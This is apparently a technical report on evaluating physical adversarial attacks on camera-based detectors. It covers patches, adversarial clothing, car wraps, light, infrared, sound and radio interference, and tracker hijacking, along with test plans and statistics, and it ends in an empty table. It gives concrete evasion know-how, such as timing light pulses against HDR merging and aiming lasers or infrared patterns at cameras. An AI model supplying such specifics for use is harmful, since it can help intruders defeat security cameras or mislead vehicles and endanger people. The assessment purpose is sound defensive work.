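The first physical attacks used printed images, which researchers photographed and gave to a classifier. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that used black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier labelled it a speed limit sign in all of the laboratory photographs and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to a detector, which has to find the sign as well as classify it, using altered stop signs that Faster R-CNN mislabelled.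 Determining how a commercial car reacts to such a sign requires a test of the whole system.

People are harder to hide than stop signs because they vary more. In 2019, Thys and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium designed a patch that hid people from a YOLO detector. According to the World Economic Forum's *This colourful picture is like an invisibility cloak for AI* (2019), a person could print the patch and hang it round their neck. The method still works on newer detectors in digital tests. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted each detector's output on clean images as a mean average precision (mAP) of 100%. The 2019 method lowered mAP to 5.7% on YOLOv2, 16.2% on YOLOv8 and 39.4% on Faster R-CNN.

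Unlike cardboard, cloth folds and stretches as the wearer moves, which distorts a printed pattern. For *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020), Xu and colleagues tracked how a moving shirt deforms and applied the same deformations to the pattern when computing it. Even with this adjustment, the shirt evaded YOLOv2 less often in physical trials (57%) than in digital ones (74%).

A car presents a different problem, because a flat patch on one door is invisible from the other side. Researchers therefore compute a pattern for the whole surface with a differentiable renderer, which is graphics software that can work out how each point of the surface affects the finished picture. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, write the altered picture as

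$$I_{\text{adv}}=m\odot R(\theta_p,\theta_l,M,T)+(1-m)\odot I.$$

$R$ renders a three-dimensional car $M$ with the surface pattern $T$, seen from position $\theta_p$ in lighting $\theta_l$. The mask $m$ is 1 where the car is and 0 elsewhere, so the rendered car replaces only those pixels of the original picture $I$. The attacker runs the detector on many such pictures and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $T$. This method covers viewing angles that a flat patch cannot, but it relies on the renderer's model of paint and light. Liu and colleagues took their pictures from CARLA, a driving simulator.

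Testing of physical attacks has lagged behind their design. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) examined how papers on these attacks ran their trials and argued that research without representative trials can harm people. According to VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020), the researchers behind the paper considered most published attacks unready for the real world. Advocates had asked them about using such attacks in situations where a failure could lead to prison. Anyone relying on a pattern in those situations would need to know how often it fails and for which people.

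### What two physical trials of 2026 tested

Both papers on "transferable physical-world" patches already mentioned rely mainly on digital results, though Yan and colleagues did record 180 physical trials of their patch, TriPatch. Volunteers wore a print 24 centimetres square at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, facing it or turned 30 degrees to either side. The team ran 20 trials in each of these nine settings.

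The researchers call 1.5 metres "far-range" for surveillance. With the same lens, the patch would appear a twentieth as wide at the yard's 30 metres as it does at 1.5 metres, so these trials provide almost no evidence about the yard. At half a metre, an image usually shows only part of a person, which may make detection difficult even without an attack. Yan and colleagues report that the system detected people without a patch, but they describe no control with a plain patch of the same size, so part of the effect may come from covering the chest.

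They report that the patch worked best from the front and at 1 to 1.5 metres, and that success at 30 degrees was "acceptable". Elsewhere they write that the detection system failed completely when volunteers wore the patch. The counted trials are better evidence than this claim, but there were only 20 per setting. Even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%, at 95% confidence.

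The claim that TriPatch is "transferable" needs checking too. When Yan and colleagues compare TriPatch with older methods, TriPatch's scores come from patches computed on the detector under test, so its part of the comparison is white-box. They report transfer separately, in a table whose labels put the tested detectors in the rows, although the text puts them in the columns. The text is probably right, because if the labels were right, a patch computed on YOLOv2 would cut Faster R-CNN's score to 1.2% on one set of photographs, while a patch computed on Faster R-CNN itself would cut it only to 28.4%. A tester who trusted the labels would choose YOLOv2 as the best surrogate.

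Zhu and colleagues computed their patch, AdvAD, using YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. They also tested grey, white and random-noise patches, which many studies omit. The table gives mAP in percent on COCO photographs with the patch pasted onto each object. AdvPatch is an older method.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 60.1 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| Grey | 58.9 | 47.0 | 56.9 |
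| White | 53.8 | 45.6 | 52.1 |
| AdvPatch | 25.2 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| AdvAD | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |

The pattern matters, since AdvAD lowers the scores far more than any plain patch does. White does more damage than grey or noise, so a tester should try several plain patches and compare the attack with the most harmful one. SSD is the only detector in the table that was not used to compute AdvAD. AdvAD beats the older method on SSD by about five points, but a single detector from an old family is weak evidence that the attack transfers to unseen detectors in general.

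The physical evidence for AdvAD consists of example pictures. In the first experiment, the researchers printed whole photographs that already contained the patch and photographed the prints. This tests the ink and the camera, but the patch always lies in the same plane as everything else in the picture. In the second, they put printed patches on cars and people indoors and outdoors. They describe the success rates as consistently high but give no rate or number of trials. An assessor can use the pictures to prove that the attack can work with a real print, but not to estimate how often it does.

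### How the scene changes the verdict

Repeating a physical trial from hundreds of positions takes a long time, and on a road it is dangerous. If its errors are known, simulation can cover the positions that were not tested physically.

In the simplest simulation, software stretches or tilts the patch and pastes it into a photograph. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) uses real street photographs containing over 14,000 road signs, each with its own geometric and lighting correction, so that a pasted patch has roughly the right shape and brightness. Its results suggested that patches may be less of a threat than earlier work implied, and that an attack's success in simpler simulations doesn't predict its success under more realistic conditions.

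REAP's patches are never printed or photographed, so the test can miss ink errors, glare and uneven blur. Each photograph also shows a sign from only one position, whereas a moving car's camera captures it from many as the car approaches. Yuan and Zhang list REAP among benchmarks with "real capture", but that description fits only the street scenes.

AdvScene instead reconstructs a place from many photographs as a cloud of small coloured blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. The software attaches the patch to an object in the reconstruction and renders the scene from new positions. Its result is an "operational envelope", the set of viewing conditions in which the attack succeeds:

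$$\mathcal{E}=\{\theta\in\Theta\mid S(\theta)=1\}.$$

Here $\theta$ describes the camera's position, direction and lens settings, $\Theta$ is the range of conditions under test, and $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it doesn't.

To check AdvScene, Yuan and Zhang printed patches, attached them to seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 pictures per scene. They compared the patches' success rate in these photographs with the rate from AdvScene and the rate from pasting a flat patch over the picture.

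| Distance | Viewing angle | Real photographs | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 63% | 50% | 59% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30% | 58% | 32% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 60% | 0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 61% | 44% | 64% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49% | 47% | 53% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 67% | 56% | 62% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 25% | 14% | 42% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20% | 8% | 35% |
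| All | All | 45% | 52% | 46% |

At close range and well to the side, the pasted patch succeeded in 60% of pictures, while the real one almost never did. An assessor who relied on pasting would have reported a serious weakness that didn't exist. But beyond one metre the pasted patch mostly did worse than the real one, so assessors can't assume that pasting overestimates the risk.

Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% agreement between AdvScene and real-world tests, calculated as 100% minus the difference between their overall success rates. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in that figure. When the error is measured separately at each of the eight combinations of distance and angle, it averages about 6 percentage points for AdvScene and about 19 for pasting. The comparison also uses only success rates, so two methods could agree perfectly while succeeding on different pictures.

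AdvScene is least accurate beyond three metres, where it overstates attack success by 15 to 17 points. Yuan and Zhang acknowledge this and restrict their main conclusions to shorter distances, but nearly all of the yard is farther away than that. The physical check also used a classifier and a patch designed to produce a chosen wrong label, so it doesn't directly confirm the results for detectors.

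Those results come from renderings of 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 driving scenes from Waymo's public dataset. Yuan and Zhang tested patches designed to hide objects from two detectors, YOLOv8 and the transformer RT-DETR. To separate the attack's effect from ordinary failures, they subtracted the share of views in which the detector missed the object without a patch. The remaining effect was largest near the view for which they had computed the patch. Larger patches worked better but still failed from far away or from the side. In the driving scenes the effect was asymmetric, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. The two detectors failed in different positions, even with the same patch size and camera path.

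The patches covered 20% of the object by default, so an assessor who uses this method should also render a plain patch as a control.

A tester can use a reconstruction of the site to find the positions where an attack seems most likely to succeed, then run most of the physical trials there. A few trials should also cover positions where the simulation predicts failure, since the table shows that simulations can overestimate or underestimate an attack's success.

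### A physical test plan

For the yard, the plan has to represent one person on foot, the real camera and the real alarm rule. The tester could use the following conditions:

| Condition | Choices |
|---|---|
| People | Six, of different heights, builds and skin tones |
| Clothing | Adversarial shirt; plain shirt of the same cut and average colour; the person's own clothes |
| Route | Towards the camera, away from it, across its view |
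| Light | Day; night with the yard's own lamps |
| Distance | Every distance on the route, with results in bands of 5–10, 10–20 and 20–30 metres |
| Camera | The installed unit with its normal settings, and any other model on the site |

Six people, three kinds of clothing, three routes and two kinds of light make 108 crossings per camera. At two minutes each, including the walk back, they take under four hours. The tester should shuffle the order of the clothes, because otherwise a change in the weather might look like an effect of the clothing.

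In the first series of trials, people wearing the shirt should walk naturally. In a second series, they can keep the pattern turned towards the camera, as a prepared intruder would. The tester should record the printer, the material and any visible folds. The tester should also photograph the shirt before and after the trials, because a shirt that stops fooling the detector after one wash is less useful to an attacker than one that works for a year.

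The main result is whether the alarm sounded on each crossing. The scores and boxes for each frame help explain that result. For example, if the score rises above 0.40 whenever an arm crosses the pattern, the arm is making the shirt fail, and a larger print might fix that.

Each person walks each route in both the adversarial and the plain shirt under the same light, which gives 36 pairs to compare. Suppose that only the adversarial shirt avoided the alarm in ten pairs, only the plain shirt did in two, and both gave the same result in the other 24. If the pattern had no effect, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur in about 4% of tests. This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but the six pairs from each person are not.

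The tester should report results for each condition, with the number of crossings. If people wearing the adversarial shirt avoid the alarm on 9 of 12 crossings towards the camera and on none of the other 24, the overall evasion rate is 25%. An intruder who knows this will walk towards the camera, where the rate is 75%. The 75% is uncertain because it comes from only 12 crossings, so the tester should repeat the successful condition with new people before rating the risk.

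Road signs and vehicle wraps need small changes to the plan. For a sign, the tester should start each approach at the distance where the detector first finds an unaltered sign, and repeat it at several speeds and in each lane. For a wrap, the tester should test views of the front, rear and both sides, and record separately whether the wrap covers the wheels and windows. The control is the same car in plain film. These tests should take place on a closed site, because a wrap or an altered sign can mislead other road users. If the camera's software includes a defence against patches, testing that defence requires a pattern computed to take it into account.

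### The wrapped car at DEF CON

A demonstration in August 2026 fell short of such a plan. Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional from Kansas City, runs noRecognition, a project that sells clothing with adversarial patterns. He presented the project on 7 August at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas. He and the car channel Donut Media had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and driven it past a camera made by Flock, a US company whose cameras record passing vehicles and their number plates.

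TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes Swearingen as saying, "We proved it was effective". The security company Bitdefender reported that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing, and that the wheels had been a challenge.

Donut Media's video, which came out later, showed more mixed results. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the system was over 90% confident that the bare car was a vehicle. With the pattern on the bodywork alone, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera stopped triggering only after the team also covered the windows. The demonstration therefore supports the narrow claim that one heavily covered car got past one camera.

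Even the narrow claim doesn't establish that the printed pattern caused the miss. Carscoops doesn't describe a pass with plain film over the body and windows, which might also have worked because a car without visible windows looks unusual. The camera might also have missed the car for an unrelated reason, which the team could check by driving an uncovered car past it immediately before and after the wrapped one. A single pass without a trigger would also be compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, at 95% confidence.

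Carscoops cites Swearingen, not Flock, as saying that the camera saves a photograph only if it detects a car with at least 75% confidence. If that figure is right, the pattern only had to lower the score from just over 90% to just under 75%. noRecognition's digital tests used a threshold of 0.25 (25%), according to Assodigitale's Italian report *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*. A car with a score of 60% would count as hidden in the road test but as detected in the digital tests.

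Reports also disagree about the eleven models the project says it tested. TechSpot writes that the patterns can defeat all eleven "open-source" algorithms, including software used in systems associated with Flock, Axon's body cameras and the face-recognition company Clearview AI. The Czech report *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, from Centrum.cz, calls them production models. Assodigitale says they include a detector taken from an installed camera, and the hamradio.my blog post *DarkCogswell* (2026) mentions several such models. These accounts can be partly compatible, because a commercial camera may run an open-source detector. But a pattern that defeats the public version may not also defeat a version the manufacturer has retrained.

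"Defeat all eleven" is ambiguous as well, since it could mean using one pattern against every model or a different pattern for each. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen says that he has beaten every model he tested but is still looking for one pattern that works on many at once. Centrum.cz also reports that no single pattern beats all eleven. This matters to buyers because a person walking through a city passes many kinds of camera in the same shirt.

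The project's 31.7 million tests were digital. Assodigitale reports that they simulated the printing and the camera, and that the project had full access to the models' weights. The best result on the detector taken from a real camera was 148 misses in 240 trials, or 62%. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval is about 55 to 68%. The 62% would be too high if the project used the same images to choose its best pattern and to measure it.

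Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that such clothing is mostly security theatre and sees no reason to trust it without serious testing. That is a fair position on noRecognition too, although the Yaris is better evidence than most clothing brands offer. Centrum.cz says that nobody has published raw logs, a complete recording or an independent audit. To check the claims, an outside tester would need:

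- the camera's model, software version, settings and actual trigger threshold
- its own event log and the uncut video for every pass, with matching clocks
- the number of passes in each condition, including all failures
- the speed, distance, angle and light, and which parts of the car the film covered
- passes with the bare car and with plain film, mixed in with the others
- the exact name, version and source of each of the eleven models
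- the digital results for each pattern on each model, on images that played no part in choosing the pattern

The tester would also need the patterns. The project keeps its strongest ones off the internet so that camera operators can't train their detectors on them, and it plans to generate a different pattern for each garment. A confidential test could protect the patterns, but a result for one shirt wouldn't apply to another. The tester would therefore have to pick several garments at random from those on sale and report how much the results vary.

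## Testing interference with light, the lens and the sensor

An intruder in ordinary clothes can also interfere with the image while the camera is forming it, for example by shining a light into the lens or sticking a film over it. Such attacks often need no knowledge of the detector, because they spoil the image before the detector receives it. Their success depends on the lens, the filter in front of the sensor, how the camera reads the sensor, and the software that turns the readings into an image. Tests on stored images leave out these factors, so the assessor has to test the camera itself.

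### Light aimed at the lens

When bright light enters a camera, some of it bounces between the glass surfaces inside the lens and forms a faint second image, called a ghost, elsewhere in the picture. The camera also shortens its exposure to cope with the brightness, which darkens the rest of the scene and makes the ghost stand out. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) used both effects to create false objects and alter real ones by projecting patterns into cameras. Purdue University's *Purdue researchers uncover vulnerability in autonomous vehicle vision systems* (2025) describes DetStorm, a latency attack that uses projected light to flood a car's cameras with false objects and delay processing. The attack needs no access to the image files.

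Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, exploit the way many cameras handle scenes with both bright and dark areas. These cameras take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them into one high dynamic range (HDR) image, on the assumption that the lighting stays the same throughout. Suppose a dark corner of the yard registers 10 units in a 1-millisecond exposure and 160 in a 16-millisecond one. A pulse of light during only the longer exposure could push the corner's reading past the sensor's maximum, say 255. Software that discards such readings would have to rely on the short exposure, in which the corner is almost black, so extra light can make the picture darker.

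The researchers tested their attack, FLASH, on eight cameras and compared it with two controls, steady light and flashing at random frequencies. FLASH made 50.0% of frames extremely dark on an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% on a Wyze security camera. The Wyze camera's built-in response to low visibility came on in all ten trials with FLASH and in none of the ten with either control. Both controls brightened the Wyze camera's picture, while FLASH made it darker than with no added light, so the timing of the pulses must matter as well as their brightness.

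These measurements describe the images and don't count missed objects. The study came closest to testing detection when it ran OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program, on a stationary device outdoors. In 23.0% of frames, the area around a traffic cone became severely dark. The display also showed neither the green planned path nor the red blocked path that appeared in the control trials. Domeke and colleagues don't attribute this to any particular part of the software.

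A darkening rate of 33.7% might not protect an intruder in the yard. If the dark frames came at random and the detector found the intruder in all the others, any three consecutive frames would have a 29% chance of all being clear, and a 200-frame crossing would almost certainly include three clear frames in a row. If the dark frames came in long blocks, the intruder might get through. The tester should therefore record which frames are dark as well as how many.

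FLASH needs a line of sight to the camera but doesn't need contact or exact synchronisation. In simulations, it worked best in dim surroundings, at short range and with the light pointing almost straight at the lens. It doesn't target sensors that capture bright and dark areas at the same moment.

### Rolling shutters and lasers

Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the image line by line, with each line starting slightly later than the one above. A short pulse of light brightens only the lines that are collecting light at that moment and leaves a stripe across the image. A camera with a global shutter exposes all lines together, so the same pulse brightens the whole frame.

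The width of the stripe depends on the exposure time. If a pulse lasts $p$, each line collects light for $e$ and successive lines start $t$ apart, the number of affected lines is about

$$n=\frac{p+e}{t}.$$

Suppose a camera reads 1,080 lines in 30 milliseconds, so $t$ is about 0.028 milliseconds. With an exposure of 1 millisecond, a 1-millisecond pulse affects 72 lines. With an exposure of 20 milliseconds, which might be needed at night, the same pulse affects 756 lines, and the stripe becomes a broad haze. A test may therefore give very different results in daylight and after dark.

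According to Domeke and colleagues, earlier rolling-shutter attacks added stripes that misled a model, erased objects or imitated traffic-light signals. In their comparison of optical attacks, these attacks require the attacker to study the particular camera first, but FLASH does not. The pulses must also stay synchronized with the frames, or the stripe moves. If the camera takes ten frames a second and the pulses come every 101 milliseconds, the stripe shifts by 36 lines per frame. It would cross a person 150 lines tall in about six frames, then leave that person uncovered for much longer than the three frames the yard's alarm needs.

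A laser can send a lot of light into the lens from far away, but it has to hit a small target. *Blinded by the beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a laser attack on the cameras of autonomous vehicles that disrupts object detection with a fixed setting, whereas earlier versions needed constant adjustment. Keeping the beam on a moving car is still hard, but the yard camera never moves, so an attacker could aim a laser once from a tripod outside the fence. Lasers can injure eyes and permanently damage a sensor, so the tester should use a spare camera of the same model in a closed room.

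### Infrared patterns

Camera sensors respond to some infrared light that people can't see. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) used this to change how traffic signs look to a camera without touching the signs. They printed a pattern of small squares on transparent film, put the film in front of an ordinary infrared torch and projected the pattern onto a sign. The torch changes the sign's colour in the picture, mostly by adding red, except where the squares block its light. The equipment cost less than $50, took tens of seconds to set up and fitted into a box about 20 centimetres long.

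The attacker chooses the squares by sending altered pictures to the sign classifier and using only the scores it returns. The search also allows for changes in brightness and alignment, as the computation of a printed patch does. The attack could hide a sign or make a system read it as a different sign of the attacker's choice. In physical trials across various distances, angles and lighting conditions, its success rate reached 100% only under the best conditions. The trials from a moving car went no faster than 30 km/h, so they don't cover the speeds driven on most roads.

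Zimmer and colleagues suggest that attackers could get the feedback they need from a debug interface or by watching how their own car's dashboard displays a manipulated sign. But the search method Zimmer and colleagues use requires scores, and a dashboard normally displays only the recognised sign. An attacker without a debug interface would have to prepare the pattern on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the car's model.

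The attack requires a camera without an infrared filter, and the researchers say that many modern cars have such cameras. Because the torch has a fixed power, its effect weakens as daylight gets stronger. A tester can check whether a camera responds to infrared light by pressing a button on a television remote control pointed at it and looking for a bright spot in the picture. The tester should repeat this after dark, because many security cameras move their filter aside at night. The yard camera is most exposed at night because it switches to infrared and there is little daylight to weaken the attack. A fixed torch couldn't keep a pattern on a walking intruder, but one aimed at the lens could cause glare in the picture without anyone nearby seeing the light.

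Thermal cameras register heat instead of reflected light, so they need separate tests. According to heise online's *Study: How thermal cameras in autonomous vehicles can be tricked*, researchers at the University of Florida found three weaknesses in how these cameras process images. Both natural heat sources and ones placed in the scene can trigger these weaknesses.

### Film and lenses in front of the camera

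Anything in front of the lens affects every frame until somebody removes it. In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented the perspective-shift attack at USENIX's *VehicleSec ’26* (2026), a symposium on vehicle security in Baltimore. According to Laskov's *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (2026), the attacker places a specific tape over the camera or the lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The attack needs physical contact, but both sensors are accessible from outside the car. Elektronikpraxis' *Autonome Fahrzeuge gegen Cyberangriffe schützen* (2026), on research at the Technical University of Munich, warns that an inconspicuous film on the sensors can cause serious accidents. This warning describes a possible consequence but doesn't give an assessor a success rate.

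Judging by its name, the attack makes objects appear in the wrong place, which a film can do by bending light. A film that bent light by five degrees would make a person 30 metres away appear 2.6 metres to one side. In the yard detector's image, where that person is 50 pixels tall, the shift would be about 73 pixels. The detector might still find the person with a high score, but the box could fall outside the marked zone, and then no alarm would sound.

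The usual accuracy test would not reveal this error. If the tester draws the correct boxes on pictures taken through the film, the detector's boxes will match them and its score will hardly change. To measure the error, the tester has to mark positions on the ground, have someone stand on them, and compare where the person appears with and without the film.

A film can also blur the picture without shifting the objects in it, and a scratch can produce streaks whenever a bright lamp is in view. An older attack, described in *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (2024), uses a small lens about 5 centimetres in front of a car's camera to change the apparent size of objects. This misleads software that estimates distance from a single image. If an object looks 10% smaller, the software may place it about 11% farther away. The University of Florida's *Simple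 visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that stripes can similarly disrupt depth estimates from stereo cameras, though this is an error in distance rather than detection.

### Sound and radio interference

Zimmer and colleagues also list ultrasonic signals and electromagnetic interference among the ways to disturb a camera.

Sound can affect cameras with image stabilisation. These cameras use a motion sensor, usually a gyroscope, to measure shake, and move the lens or the image sensor to cancel it. At certain frequencies, sound makes the tiny moving parts of the gyroscope vibrate, causing it to register a rotation that isn't happening. The camera compensates for this false rotation and blurs an otherwise sharp picture.

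Blur depends on the exposure time. If the gyroscope reports a false rotation of 10 degrees a second and the camera fully corrects for it, an exposure of a thirtieth of a second blurs the yard detector's image by about 5 pixels. A person by the far fence is only 20 pixels wide, so this could matter. At a thousandth of a second, the blur is less than a fifth of a pixel. The attacker also has to find the gyroscope's frequency and deliver enough sound from where they stand. A camera without stabilisation doesn't need this test.

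A strong radio signal can induce voltages in the sensor's circuits or cable, which may appear in the picture as noise, stripes or missing lines. The effect depends on the signal's frequency, the shielding, and the cable's length and direction. In open space, doubling the distance requires four times the transmitter power to produce the same signal strength at the sensor. Tests belong in a shielded chamber because the signal could disturb other equipment.

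### Deciding which tests a site needs

The assessor can rule out many of these tests by inspecting the camera and walking round the site.

| Interference | Camera it can affect | What the attacker needs | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsed light (FLASH) | Merges successive exposures | Line of sight; pulses that fall unevenly across the exposures | Distance, daylight, poor aim |
| Stripes | Rolling shutter | Light that reaches the lens; timing matched to the camera | Long exposures, which spread the stripes |
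| Laser | Any with an exposed lens | Line of sight and accurate aim | Movement of the camera |
| Infrared pattern | No infrared filter, or one that moves aside at night | Line of sight to the object | Daylight |
| Film or extra lens | Any within reach | Physical contact or a mount close to the lens | Regular inspection |
| Sound | Stabilised by a motion sensor | The right frequency at sufficient volume | Distance, short exposures |
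| Radio signal | Poorly shielded sensor or cable | The right frequency at sufficient power | Distance, shielding |

The yard camera is mounted five metres up a wall inside a fence. A visitor would need a ladder to put a film on the lens, but an employee who cleans it already has a way to reach it. If a public road ran past the fence, light attacks would matter more, because an attacker could carry them out without entering the yard. A camera on a car parked in the street is easier to tamper with, and the car's owner may not look at it for weeks.

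A second sensor reduces the need for a test only if the same interference doesn't affect it. A contact sensor on the yard's fence would still work while a torch dazzled the camera, but a second camera beside the first might fail too. In a car, the lidar may not be a safe backup against the perspective-shift attack, which can target the lidar as well as the camera.

### Controls, and results from other cameras

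Ordinary glare and dirt can cause the same failures as an attacker. In tests by the German motoring club ADAC, several cars' emergency braking systems reacted too late in the dark to people wearing reflective strips. Kellerhoff (2026) writes in *Notbremsassistenten* that the delays may be caused by problems with capturing the image and recognising people. The US road safety regulator NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's driving software fails to detect reduced visibility and warn the driver in time, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The letter, dated July 2026, does not establish a defect.

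As with patches, each test needs its own controls:

| Test | Controls |
|---|---|
| Pulsed light or laser | Steady light of the same average brightness; random flashes; low sun or headlights |
| Infrared pattern | The same torch without the pattern |
| Film on the lens | Plain clear film; dust; water drops |
| Sound | Equally loud sound at other frequencies |
| Radio signal | The same power at other frequencies |

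If a dirty lens makes the detector miss as many people as the film does, the operator has a maintenance problem even without an attacker. The threat model should include anyone who owns a torch if a steady torch works as well as FLASH.

A result from one camera may not hold for another. The cameras that Domeke and colleagues tested responded to FLASH with darkening, brightening, exposure changes, glare or a local loss of visibility. Manufacturers keep most of their image-processing software secret, so a tester usually can't predict how a camera will respond. An attacker can't either, unless they have rehearsed on the same camera model. The attack is therefore less dependable than its low technical requirements suggest.

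Identical cameras may respond differently if one has HDR switched off or a different limit on its exposure time. An update can also change how the camera merges exposures without changing the detector, so the operator should repeat the light tests after each update.

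## Testing whether a missed detection changes what the whole system does

In most systems, other software decides what to do with the detector's boxes. A car's software links the boxes from successive frames into tracks, compares them with lidar, radar or a map, and plans when to brake or steer. In the yard, the three-frame rule, the siren and the guard come after the detector. Each of these steps can correct the detector's mistake or make it worse, so a test of the detector alone can't show whether the mistake would make a car hit someone or let an intruder in.

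A large fall in mean average precision (mAP) may not change how a car behaves. If an attack hides pedestrians only when they are 60 metres away, mAP drops, but a car that detects them at 40 metres may still have time to stop. False boxes that last for one frame also lower mAP, but most trackers discard them. However, even a few errors can cause a collision if they occur in the second when the car has to start braking.

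### Runs of missed frames

A tracker usually starts a track after several detections of the same object, predicts the object's position through short gaps, and deletes the track after a set number of misses. Suppose a pattern hides a person in 70% of frames and the tracker deletes a track after ten misses in a row. If misses were independent, the probability of missing the person in all ten frames of a given window would be $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. If the pattern hid the person in 90% of frames, the probability would be $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

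A long encounter contains many such windows. Over 200 frames, the 70% pattern would have a more than 80% chance of producing at least one run of ten misses. The tester therefore needs to know how long the encounter lasts and at what point losing the track would do harm.

In practice, misses cluster, because distance, light and folds change little from one frame to the next. Suppose the pattern still hides the person in 70% of frames, but a miss is followed by another miss 95% of the time. The chance of missing the person in all ten frames of a window is then $0.7\times0.95^9$, or 44%, compared with 3% if misses were independent. The average miss rate is the same in both cases, so the tester has to measure how many misses occur in a row.

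In the yard, correlated errors can make the alarm more likely to sound, because it depends on runs of detections. Suppose the pattern hides its wearer in 90% of the frames in a 200-frame crossing. If errors were independent, three detections in a row would occur in only about 16% of crossings. If the 20 detected frames were consecutive, for instance while the wearer turned round, the alarm would sound every time. For each crossing, the tester should record which frames contain a detection and report the longest runs of detections and of misses.

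### Attacks on the tracker

In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019, later published at ICLR 2020), Jia, Lu and colleagues attacked the tracker through the detector. In the common design they used, a Kalman filter estimates each object's position and velocity and predicts its position in the next frame. The tracker then matches new boxes to these predictions by overlap. The settings recommended for 30 frames a second start a track after 6 detections and delete it after 60 misses, or two seconds.

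Simply hiding an object would therefore take 60 misses in a row, which the researchers express as a required success rate of over 98%. That figure is a poor threshold because an average success rate doesn't show whether the misses are consecutive. If errors are independent, an attack with a success rate of 59 in 60 would delete the track in only 36% of 60-frame windows. An attack that worked only for two unbroken seconds of a ten-second approach would delete the track, although its average success rate would be 20%.

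Their own attack, tracker hijacking, needs far fewer frames:

1. A patch on a car hides the car's real box and creates a false one slightly to the side.
2. The tracker matches the false box to the car's track and concludes that the car is moving sideways.
3. The attack stops and the real box returns, but it is now too far from the predicted position to match.
4. The old track drifts on for up to 60 frames, while the real car has no track until the detector has found it in 6 frames.

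A parked car can seem to pull out into the road, which may cause an emergency stop. A car in front can also seem to move out of the way. In this second case, the real car is missing for only 0.2 seconds at the recommended settings. A following car at 50 km/h covers 2.8 metres in that time, so the danger depends heavily on the gap between the cars.

Hijacking took two to three frames on average. With three frames, it succeeded in nearly all cases, while hiding the object worked at most 25% of the time. But Jia and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the real box no longer matched any existing track, not when a car crashed. They used YOLOv3 as the detector and digitally altered 20 recorded clips, which they had chosen by hand from 100. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) applied the idea of attacking the tracker to pedestrians.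 Such an attack matters for a security system that sounds an alarm only when a single track crosses a line or stays in an area too long.

### Stop signs in a simulated city

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published stop-sign attacks make a car drive past the sign. They printed the altered signs, put them beside a real road and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4. They used the videos to calculate how often each detector missed the sign in each of nine distance bands. They then deleted the sign from the detector's output at those rates in a driving simulator, and let a tracker, planner and controller drive the car.

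They tested five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. None caused a single violation, although the most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2% per frame. Zero violations in ten runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence, but the measurements also show why the attacks failed. A car needs a distance of

$$d=vt_r+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

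to stop, where $v$ is its speed, $t_r$ the delay before it brakes and $a$ its deceleration. At 30 mph, braking at 6 m/s² takes 15 metres, not counting the delay. In one of the attacks, YOLOv3 still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the car had a track of it in time to stop.

The 71.2% is also a poor measure of the attack's effect. It is an average over all nine bands, and the detector, YOLOv2, never found even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged the same way, YOLOv2 missed the unaltered sign in 66% of frames, so the attack added about five percentage points.

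Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks in two ways. First, they optimised the patterns mainly for small images of the sign, because a car approaching at constant speed records more frames in which the sign is small. The sign's size in pixels, $s$, is inversely proportional to its distance, so the share of frames at each size is proportional to $1/s^2$. For example, the sign takes twice as long to grow from 30 to 60 pixels as from 60 to 120. Second, they ignored distances at which the car was too close to stop or too far away for the detector to find the sign even without an attack.

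| Attack and detector | Frames in which the sign was missed: original / redesigned | Runs with a violation, original | Runs with a violation, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
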